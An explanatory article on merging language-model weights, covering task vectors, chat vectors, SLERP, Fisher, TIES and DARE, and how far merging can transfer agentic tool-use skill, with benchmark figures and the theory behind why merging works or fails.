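# Transferring agentic skill between language models by merging weights

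## What does it mean to add one model's skill to another?

Model merging makes a new language model from existing ones by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside them, with no further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace it to a technique for averaging snapshots of a single training run. People now use it to combine models that different groups trained for different jobs, and the combined model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. One such job is acting as an agent, which can mean searching the web, running code, or changing a customer's order. How much of that ability merging can move from one model to another depends a good deal on how one defines the ability.

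### Weights and where they come from

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A model with 8 billion parameters is roughly a list of 8 billion such numbers plus an architecture, the fixed plan for how the units are connected. Training means adjusting the numbers until the model's outputs improve.

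The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Post-training then prepares it for a specific job. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. For an agent, an attempt might be a whole session with a search engine, scored on whether the final answer was right.

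Fine-tuning can change every weight, but a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter holds 131,072, less than one percent as many. The product BA is an ordinary weight difference, so the arithmetic of merging applies to it too.

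People outside the large laboratories can do this too, because many developers release their models' weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Most such releases leave out the training data and training code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them. Without the data and code, it is hard for outsiders to reproduce the model, but they can still add or subtract its weights. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but can't undo the release.

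### Tool calls, judgement and finished tasks

Definitions of agency tend to make it a matter of degree. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) quotes a definition from OpenAI researchers, under which a system is more agentic the better it can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes measuring a goal's complexity by the number and sequence of steps needed to reach it. For the purpose of merging, agentic skill means the ability to pursue a goal over many turns by choosing actions, making tool calls and using the results. A working agent also depends on scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Merging changes only the model's weights, not the scaffolding.

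Researchers test this ability at several levels, and the scores come apart badly.

The most basic level is **call formatting**. A developer lists the available tools in the prompt. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text (usually in JSON) that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Outside software intercepts the text, runs the tool and returns the result. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test, much of which checks only whether the model named the right tool with the right parameters.

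**Call judgement** is knowing whether to make a call at all. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gave models questions that no model could answer without a tool, and offered four responses: answer anyway, call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or say that the available tools are inadequate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, favoured a tool call in 67% of the cases where the prompt offered no tools. The 70B version got 68.3% of BFCL's human-written calls right, but held back on only 36.5% of the questions where no available tool was relevant. These are old models, so the more durable finding is that when Ross and colleagues trained an 8B model specifically on judgement, its score for holding back rose from 36.3% to 78.1%, while its score for correct calls hardly changed (62.2% to 62.5%).

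Judgement about when to call a tool also has parts. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs each task without the tool, with compulsory use of the tool, and with a free choice, to separate whether the tool helps from whether the model calls it when it helps. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a model's internal state, taken before the model has produced a word, indicates whether the task needs a tool. Steering the model with that readout cut tool calls by 38%, with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. So if a merged model shows better judgement than the recipient did, the donor may have supplied it, or the merge may have brought out something the recipient could already compute.

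**Task completion** is the level most people have in mind when they say "agent". The clearest numbers come from *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning it on multi-step interactions. One of its tests, Tau2, simulates customer-service jobs in retail, air travel and telecoms, and scores whether the model completes them.

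| Qwen3-8B, % correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One simple tool call (BFCL) | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Holding back when no tool is relevant (BFCL) | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Tool calls over several turns (BFCL) | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| Finished customer-service jobs (Tau2) | 25.0 | 74.2 |

The top row shows no benefit from the training, although the score in the bottom row nearly tripled. The multi-turn score is also a poor guide to the score in the row below it, since EnvFactory-8B, another public agent model, scores 68% on multi-turn but finishes only 26.7% of the Tau2 jobs. Hu and colleagues ran each task once, and a single airline task is worth about five points of the airline score, so small differences mean little here, but a gap of almost fifty points is large enough to be meaningful. Some language models do much better on Tau2, and the same comparison lists closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic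 at about 85%. But at 8 billion parameters, which is about the size of model in most merging experiments, a claim that a merged model "can use tools" is not very informative unless the reader knows which of these abilities the benchmark scored.

### The arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the operation its standard form. Take a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and subtract one from the other, number by number:

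τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

Here θ (theta) is the full list of a model's weights. The difference τ (tau) is the task vector, and it records everything that fine-tuning changed. To merge, multiply the task vector by a number λ (lambda), the merge coefficient, and add it to some other model of the same architecture:

θ_new = θ_recipient + λτ

The model that supplies the task vector is the donor, and the one that receives it is the recipient. Suppose a model had four weights instead of billions, and donor A's fine-tuning produced the task vector τA below.

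| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| τA | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Base + τA (λ = 1) | 1.40 | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Base + 0.5 τA (λ = 0.5) | 1.20 | 0.45 | −0.19 | 0.15 |

With λ = 1, the sum is donor A again, because the base weights that were subtracted are added back. With λ = 0.5, it is a model halfway between the base and the donor.

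Adding τA to a different model trained from the same base can undo some of that model's own training. For example, if the recipient's training raised weight 2 to 0.70 and lowered weight 4 to −0.10, its weights are (1.00, 0.70, −0.20, −0.10), and adding τA in full gives (1.40, 0.60, −0.18, 0.20). Weight 1 receives the donor's whole change without undoing any of the recipient's. Training had moved weight 2 in opposite directions in the two models, so the merge reverses half of the recipient's increase. On weight 4, it more than reverses the recipient's decrease. If the recipient needed those changes for some skill, that skill suffers. This is called interference.

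Averaging the two models is a different operation, though people often call both merging. The average of donor A and this recipient is (1.20, 0.55, −0.19, 0.10), which equals the base plus half of each model's task vector. Adding τA to the recipient at λ = 0.5 instead gives (1.20, 0.65, −0.19, 0.05), which keeps all of the recipient's task vector and adds half of the donor's.

A chat vector is a task vector from a general-purpose chat model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of Meta's base model LLaMA-2 from those of LLaMA-2-chat. They added the difference to a copy of LLaMA-2 that they had trained further on 3.1 billion tokens (word fragments) of Traditional Chinese. The formula is the same as before, but the recipient now differs from the base because of long further training that played no part in making the chat vector. The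 recipient and LLaMA-2-chat share a lineage, the chain of earlier models from which their weights descend, and the method relies on this shared ancestry for the vector to work despite the recipient's further training.

The formula doesn't guarantee a working model. The sum tends to work when both models started from the same weights, because fine-tuning then moves each only a short way. The choice of λ can also matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 score a 13-billion-parameter Chinese LLaMA model's answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. The average was 7.07 with the whole chat vector added and 4.61 with half of it. When the recipient had already had instruction training in Chinese, the averages were nearly the same, at 7.86 and 7.89. This may mean that λ matters most when the recipient depends on the donor for the skill, but one model and 80 questions are too little evidence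 to be sure.

People usually find λ by trying several values on held-out test questions, which requires running models but not training them. Ilharco and colleagues searched for donors the same way. They found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing weights, and tried adding each one's task vector to their own text classifiers. The best choices raised the average score on four tasks only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, but the researchers needed nothing from the models' makers beyond the files already on the site.

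### How merging differs from distillation

Distillation is an older and better-known way to pass skill between models, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and that it can spread capabilities even from closed models. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, while merging requires the donor's weights, the base's weights, and a recipient of matching shape. The student and teacher therefore need not share ancestry or architecture.

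But distillation, unlike merging, needs a training run. When Ross and colleagues fine-tuned their 4B and 8B models, partly on text written by another model, each took three to four hours on eight machines with eight high-end chips each, which is a small run by the field's standards. Merging an 8B model takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 24 billion operations. Training the same model on 19 million tokens, roughly the amount in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, takes about 9 × 10^17 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six per weight per token), or about forty million times as many. Someone still has to train the donor, so merging only saves the recipient's owner from repeating that training. The merge also leaves behind no dataset or training code, and almost no trace in a log of computing time.

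That missing record is why the question matters to people who write rules for AI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but permit "Tool AI", meaning AI that people control and use rather than AI that rivals or replaces them. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to tell the two kinds apart. One candidate is training-run inspection, which means checking the compute logs, data, code or declared recipe to learn what a developer trained. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require reports containing all training code and data, and would restrict larger runs to a whitelist of techniques. Its thresholds are based on amounts of computing and don't distinguish tools from agents, so a regime that used inspection to enforce Aguirre's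 distinction would combine the two proposals. It would also share a weakness that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges in checks on large-scale development, which is that a developer might break a rule using only a small amount of computing. A merge takes very little computing. If adding a task vector can turn a permitted tool into something that finishes long tasks by itself, an inspector could read complete and accurate records of the recipient's training and still be wrong about what the merged model can do.

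## Why can adding weight differences carry a skill, and when does it fail?

A weight's effect depends on thousands of other weights before and after it, so a change that helps one model could be noise in another. It therefore isn't obvious that subtracting one network's weights from another's should isolate a skill. Researchers first found that the method worked through experiments. The theory that came afterwards is still incomplete, but it predicts several of the ways that merging fails.

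### The founding experiments

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues tried adding task vectors, subtracting them, and combining them into analogies. Most of their tests used CLIP, an OpenAI model that can classify an image by picking the caption that fits it best. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight image classification datasets, including ones of car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and computed a task vector from each copy.

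Adding two of these vectors to the original CLIP gave a model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the two specialised models' accuracy. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%.

Subtracting a vector removed the skill. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Subtraction also worked on text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs in a sample of 1,000 fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

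The analogies are the strangest of these results. Suppose one has labelled Amazon reviews, marked positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. Ilharco and colleagues built a vector for judging Yelp reviews out of three others:

τ(Yelp, sentiment) = τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, plain text) − τ(Amazon, plain text)

This beat using the Amazon vector alone on all three sizes of T5, a Google text model, that were tested, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. With the two sites' roles swapped, the gains were 0.4 to 1.9 points. A similar method using photographs and sketches raised CLIP's accuracy on a category with no training data by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting and labelling a hundred examples would.

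These are small models by current standards, and none of the tasks required a model to act, see what happened, and act again.

### Small changes add up

The simplest explanation comes from calculus. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. If a task vector τ is small enough, then

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base model, and ∇f, the gradient, lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The dot means that one multiplies each weight's change by its slope and sums the results. Now put in two task vectors:

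f(x; θ₀ + τA + τB) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τA · ∇f(x; θ₀) + τB · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The effects of the two vectors add, meaning that each changes the output in the same way whether or not the other is present.

The formula ignores interactions between the two changes, and these interactions grow quickly as the changes get larger. For example, a toy network might output the product of two weights, both equal to 1. If τA adds 0.1 to the first weight and τB adds 0.1 to the second, the formula predicts an output of 1.2, but the true output is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If each vector instead adds 1, ten times as much, the formula predicts 3 but the true output is 4, an error a hundred times as large.

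The same reasoning applies to adding a chat vector to a recipient that has trained further since leaving the base. The vector's effect on the recipient is roughly τ · ∇f(x; θ_recipient), so it matches the effect on the base to the extent that the slopes at the two models are similar. The transfer can still work after long further training, provided that the training changes those slopes little.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the straight-line formula fully explains why adding task vectors works. They fine-tuned CLIP on the same eight tasks, then put the resulting task vectors into the formula instead of the real network. If the explanation were complete, the formula and the real network should have scored about the same. The table gives the average accuracy after adding all eight vectors and, in brackets, the share of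 each method's single-task accuracy that remained.

| | ViT-B/32 (smaller CLIP) | ViT-L/14 (larger CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any addition | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Real network | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Straight-line formula, same vectors | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Straight-line formula, vectors trained for it | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The straight-line formula recovers a bit over a third of the real network's gain in the smaller model and about half in the larger one. So linearity alone does not explain why task arithmetic works, and a good part of the skill depends on interactions among weights that the formula leaves out. But the figures in brackets are higher for the formula than for the real network. The formula gives a worse classifier whose vectors are easier to add, as one would expect if those interactions make fine-tuning more powerful but its results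 harder to combine. Training the vectors for the straight-line version from the start recovered the lost accuracy, but someone merging a downloaded model can't change how it was trained.

### Keeping each change to its own inputs

Merging can fail even if the effects of the weight differences add perfectly. Suppose τA teaches a model to read traffic signs and τB teaches it to recognise cars. With perfect addition, the merged model's output on a picture of a traffic sign shifts by the effect of τA plus the effect of τB. If τB substantially changes the output on traffic signs, the merged model's output is wrong.

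What the method needs is for each vector to change the output on its own task's inputs and leave it alone elsewhere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this weight disentanglement. For two tasks and any merge coefficients in the working range, it requires

- f(x; θ₀ + λA τA + λB τB) = f(x; θ₀ + λA τA) when x belongs to task A,
- the same with A and B exchanged when x belongs to task B, and
- f(x; θ₀ + λA τA + λB τB) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to neither.

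They measured how far CLIP departs from this by counting how often the merged model's answer differed from that of the model with only the relevant vector. The answers rarely differed near the base model, but differed more often once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common experience that the best λ is often below 1. Larger models were also better disentangled, which is mildly encouraging for extrapolating from CLIP to language models many times its size.

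Still, weight disentanglement is close to a restatement of "task arithmetic works". Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, make this complaint and propose a cause. Under the straight-line approximation, the condition for τB to leave task A alone is

τB · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x in task A.

They prove that this holds if the two tasks use entirely separate internal features, where a feature is roughly one column of a weight matrix. Fine-tuning on cars then changes only columns that the output on traffic signs is insensitive to. They also concede that the guarantee doesn't apply when tasks share features, as real tasks often do.

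This is a serious limitation for agents. A model that searches the web and a model that answers medical questions both need to follow instructions, keep track of a conversation and write fluent text, so they very likely share features. To address this, Liu and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of the weight update perpendicular to one another. Again, the people who train the donor have to apply this remedy.

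People often use the angle between two task vectors as a quick check for whether they will interfere. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and speculated that this is why adding them works. If a model's outputs change linearly with its weights, fine-tuning on task A builds τA out of the gradients on A's training examples. When τB is perpendicular to all of those gradients, adding it leaves the outputs on those examples unchanged, and τB is also perpendicular to τA. But τB can be perpendicular to τA and still change the outputs on individual examples a lot, if those changes are in opposite directions and cancel in the total. A right angle is also weak evidence by itself because two random directions in a space with many millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The exceptions are more informative. The vectors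 that overlapped most came from related tasks, such as two digit-reading tasks and a traffic-sign task that also requires reading digits.

### Straight paths between models

Another line of research starts from the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is one possible setting of the weights. Training moves a model downhill, so two trained models sit at two low points, and their average is the midpoint of the straight line between them. The average is good if that midpoint is in the same valley as the two models, and bad if it is on top of a ridge.

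*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines linear mode connectivity using the error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ as α goes from 0 to 1, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two networks. The barrier is the highest error along this path minus the average error of the two networks. The networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero (the paper allows up to two percentage points).

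"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" trained two copies of an image network on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error at points on the straight line between their weights. When the copies split before any training, the error along the line rose to the level of guessing for every network but the smallest. This barrier disappeared when the copies split a little later, after 3% of the training run for the small ResNet-20 and about 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

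A pre-trained base model is well past that point, so fine-tuned copies of it should be connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* for image models fine-tuned on photographs, drawings and chest X-rays. Models trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights. So a shared starting point isn't enough unless it comes from earlier training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the same with task vectors. When they trained the smaller CLIP-type network from a random start on each of the eight tasks, it scored 48.5% on average, but adding all the vectors together gave 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%.

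Distance is part of the reason. Song and Zheng give a standard bound:

loss(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − average loss of θ₁ and θ₂ ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the landscape can change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two models. On clip-art images, Neyshabur and colleagues' fine-tuned models were 178 units apart and their from-scratch models 822. The from-scratch models were 4.6 times as far apart, so their bound is about 21 times as loose for the same L. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual damage can be much smaller.

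How far a donor's weights move also depends on how it was trained. Ilharco and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, meaning larger steps during fine-tuning, hurt merged models sooner than individual ones. A donor can therefore do well on its own benchmark and still merge poorly. They also found that vectors taken after only a few hundred steps worked about as well as the final ones, at least for two of the image tasks.

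One reason not to rely too heavily on connectivity is that a shared base does not always produce it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined many copies of BERT, a Google text model, fine-tuned on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They fell into two clusters, with barriers between the clusters but not within them. Models in one cluster relied on which words the sentences shared, while those in the other were sensitive to grammar. Both kinds did similarly well on the ordinary test and differed only on sentences written to expose reliance on shared words. Two agent models with the same score might likewise use different strategies and merge badly, and comparing their scores beforehand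 would not reveal the problem.

The second reason is geometric. Averaging a donor and a recipient gives a point on the line between them, such as the midpoint, which is the base plus half of each task vector. Full addition gives the base plus all of each task vector, which is off that line and twice as far from the base as the midpoint. These connectivity experiments also used pairs of models trained for the same task, not a donor and a recipient with different skills. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) comes closer to current practice by applying the connectivity argument to "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of language models, but it too concerns only points between two models.

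### When the coordinates don't correspond

Models that were pre-trained separately have a more basic problem, because weight number 5,000 in one doesn't correspond to weight number 5,000 in the other.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a second weight and adds the products.

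| | Unit 1: in, out | Unit 2: in, out | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 1, 3 | −1, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Network Q | −1, 5 | 1, 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Average of P and Q | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are the same network with the units listed in a different order, so they give the same output for every input. Averaging their weights, however, produces a network that always outputs zero. Adding a task vector from P to Q fails for the same reason. Suppose that fine-tuning P raises the outgoing weight of unit 1 from 3 to 4, which strengthens its response to positive inputs. In Q, unit 1 handles negative inputs, so adding the same difference leaves Q's output for x = 2 at 6 and raises its output for x = −2 from 10 to 12.

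Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings for ResNet-50 at about 10^55,109, so two training runs from different random starts have essentially no chance of reaching the same one. Fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units, so models with a common base keep the ordering that pre-training gave them. Lineage therefore matters much more than architecture. If two 8-billion-parameter models have different bases but weight matrices of identical shape, the subtraction and addition will run without an error, but the result can still be useless.

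*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries beyond reordering. Researchers have had some success matching the units of separately trained networks before merging them. But Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that simply adding weight differences may fail even between two releases of the same design if their pre-training differed enough.

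### What happens over many turns

None of these experiments involved an agent, so what they imply for one is a matter of inference.

Someone merging an agent wants the donor's skill to work on the recipient's subject, which perfect disentanglement would prevent. Suppose the donor learned to use a search engine on general-knowledge questions and the recipient learned medicine. Under the strict definition, the merged model would search on general-knowledge questions exactly as the donor does, and answer medical questions exactly as the recipient does, without searching. A useful merged model would search when a medical question calls for it. For that, the donor's vector has to change behaviour in the right way on inputs outside the donor's training data. Ilharco and colleagues' analogies are some evidence that vectors can combine like this, but only for classifying texts and images.

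A photograph of a traffic sign is the same whichever model classifies it, but an agent's second input includes its own first action and the tool's response. If merging changes the first search query slightly, the model reads different results, writes a different second query, and may soon be in a situation that neither parent met in training. A low loss barrier on recorded text therefore doesn't guarantee that the merged model will behave well on the histories it produces itself, because the recordings contain someone else's actions.

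Small losses in accuracy per step also compound over a long job. If a job takes 20 steps and any wrong step ruins it, a donor that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67% of its jobs. If interference lowers the accuracy per step to 95%, the merged model finishes 36%. A benchmark of single tool calls would show a drop of three points, and most people would call the merge successful, even though the rate of finished jobs had nearly halved.

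Real errors are not independent, and the calculation could be wrong in either direction. A mistake can make the next one more likely because it leaves the model with a confusing history to read. But many mistakes are repairable. A badly formed call usually produces an error message, and a competent agent reads it and tries again. If the merged model in the example repaired half of its mistakes before they did any harm, it would finish 60% of its jobs instead of 36%. Noticing and repairing mistakes is itself a learned skill, though, and a merge can damage it. Single-call tests don't measure this skill because they stop at the first call.

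## How do merging methods handle conflicting updates?

Donor A from the earlier example had the task vector τA = (0.40, −0.10, 0.02, 0.30). Suppose a second donor, B, was fine-tuned from the same base and has the task vector τB = (0.20, 0.30, 0.01, −0.10). One can add or average the two vectors.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
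| τA | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| τB | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

Neither result is ideal. Both donors' training moved weight 1 in the same direction, so the sum moves it further than either did alone. Their training moved weight 2 in opposite directions, so the merged model gets an increase of only 0.20 or 0.10, although B's training added 0.30. Merging methods differ mainly in how they handle such weights, and each relies on a guess about which changes matter.

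### Task arithmetic: one number for every weight

Task arithmetic multiplies the sum of the task vectors by a single number, λ. With two donors, λ = 1 gives the row marked "Sum" and λ = 0.5 gives the row marked "Average". The method is based on a guess that task vectors mostly don't conflict, so the main danger is that adding several moves the model too far. Changing λ adjusts the overall size of the move but not the relative sizes of the changes to different weights. In this example, the change to weight 2 is a third of the change to weight 1 whatever λ is.

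Choosing λ requires held-out questions but no training data, and the best value tends to fall as the number of donors grows. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) merged seven versions of T5-large, each fine-tuned on a different language task. The best λ was 0.9 or 1 for each of the ten pairs they tried, but 0.5 for all seven together.

### SLERP: interpolation along an arc

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) treats each layer's weights as an arrow and rotates one model's arrow towards the other's. As *SimMerge* (2026) sets out the steps, one scales both arrows to length 1, finds the angle φ between them, and takes a point on the arc that joins them:

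SLERP(α) = [sin((1 − α)φ) / sin φ] θ₁ + [sin(αφ) / sin φ] θ₂

In SLERP, α runs from 0 (all of the first model) to 1 (all of the second). SLERP follows an arc because averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc between them has length 1. This protects the overall size of the weights but doesn't resolve conflicts at individual weights. SLERP works on finished models and needs neither data nor the base model.

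For models with a common base, SLERP's arc and the straight line of plain averaging are usually almost the same. At α = 0.5, both multipliers in the SLERP formula equal 1/(2 cos(φ/2)), which is 0.71 when the models are at a right angle and 0.5005 when they are 5 degrees apart. A plain average uses exactly 0.5. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a popular open-source merging library, reports results from merging the chat version of Llama-2-7B with Meditron-7B, a medical model from the same base. Across six benchmarks, SLERP and plain averaging never differed by more than half a point. SLERP's largest lead over averaging on any of the medical tests was 0.26 points, far too small to support the paper's suggestion that SLERP is the best method for them.

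SLERP also merges only two models at a time. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to merge a pair, then merge the result with the next model, and so on. The order then matters because, with an equal mix at each step, the third of three models gets about half the influence and the first two get about a quarter each.

### Fisher merging: averaging by importance

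A weight can matter a great deal to one model and hardly at all to another. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, use this to decide whose value should count for more. Their measure is the Fisher information. For each example in a sample of the model's training data, one computes how fast the log-probability of an output changes as the weight changes, squares it, and averages the results. A high value means that even a small change to the weight would noticeably alter what the model produces. Each merged weight is then a weighted average:

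θ_merged = (λA FA θA + λB FB θB) / (λA FA + λB FB)

FA and FB are the Fisher values of this weight in the two models, and λA and λB set how much each model counts overall. In the example, weight 2 is 0.40 in donor A and 0.80 in donor B. If its Fisher value is 1 in A and 9 in B, and the models count equally, the merged value is (0.40 + 7.20)/10 = 0.76, compared with a plain average of 0.60.

The formula comes from treating each trained weight as the centre of a bell curve of plausible values, with a narrower curve where the Fisher value is higher. The merged model is the one with the highest probability under all the curves together. If every curve has the same width, the result is the plain average, so plain averaging in effect assumes that every weight matters equally to every model. Fisher merging still assumes that each weight matters independently of the others, because accounting for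 how weights matter in combination would need a matrix with 6.4 × 10^19 entries for an 8-billion-parameter model. If a weight is important to both donors and training moved it in opposite directions, the formula still gives a compromise, which may work well for neither.

Fisher merging takes more computation than the methods above because it requires examples from the training data and a gradient for each one. Matena and Raffel used up to 4,096 examples per model. With BERT, 256 examples gave 72.7% accuracy on a sentence-reasoning test, compared with 73.4% for the whole training set. The method uses the gradients only to measure sensitivity, not to train the model, but computing them takes about as much computation as training on the same examples.

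Later work found ways to estimate Fisher information that take less computation and give better results. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) computes gradients on the dataset's own labels instead of on outputs sampled from the model. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) skips the calculation and reuses the running record of squared gradients that common training software already keeps. Reusing this record beat ordinary Fisher merging by a considerable margin on eight datasets, but someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without it.

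### TIES: trim, vote, average

Yadav and colleagues attribute interference to two causes. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that do nothing useful, and these dilute another model's important changes when the weights are averaged. Also, when two models change the same weight in opposite directions, the changes cancel. TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") addresses both problems.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the entries of largest size and set the rest to zero.
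2. Elect: for each weight, add up the upward changes and the downward changes across all donors, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the entries that point in the chosen direction, ignoring zeros.

In the example, keeping three of the four entries removes 0.02 from τA and 0.01 from τB.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τA after trimming | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
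| τB after trimming | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Total upward change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total downward change | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Elected direction | up | up | none | up |
| Average of entries that agree | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Adding this to the base with λ = 1 gives a model with weights (1.30, 0.80, −0.20, 0.30). Weight 2 now has all of B's change, and weight 4 has all of A's.

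But when a donor loses the vote on a weight, TIES discards that donor's change to it. A's training lowered weight 2 from 0.50 to 0.40. Simple addition raises it to 0.70, and TIES raises it to 0.80, further from A's value. Using TIES therefore means assuming that larger changes are more important.

Yadav and colleagues found decent evidence for that assumption in tests on eleven versions of T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, each with a small adapter trained for one task. Keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries gave about the same performance as keeping them all. Reversing the signs of those largest entries ruined performance, while reversing the signs of the other 80% had little effect.

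The vote on signs is less reliable. When the researchers replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks at once, the merged model's average score rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. So most of what TIES lost in this experiment came from choosing wrong signs. Getting the right signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid. Estimating them with 32 examples per task raised the score only to 67.7%.

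TIES needs the base model's weights, but it needs data only for tuning its settings. By default, it keeps 20% of entries and sets λ to 1. Its λ isn't comparable with task arithmetic's, because TIES averages the updates and task arithmetic adds them. For the seven T5-large tasks, the best λ was 1.7 for TIES and 0.5 for task arithmetic.

### DARE: drop at random and rescale

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, take the idea of useless changes further. DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, without regard to its size, and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. An entry δ then has the expected value

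(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ

With p = 0.5, for instance, the first entry of τA becomes either 0 or 0.80, which averages to the original 0.40.

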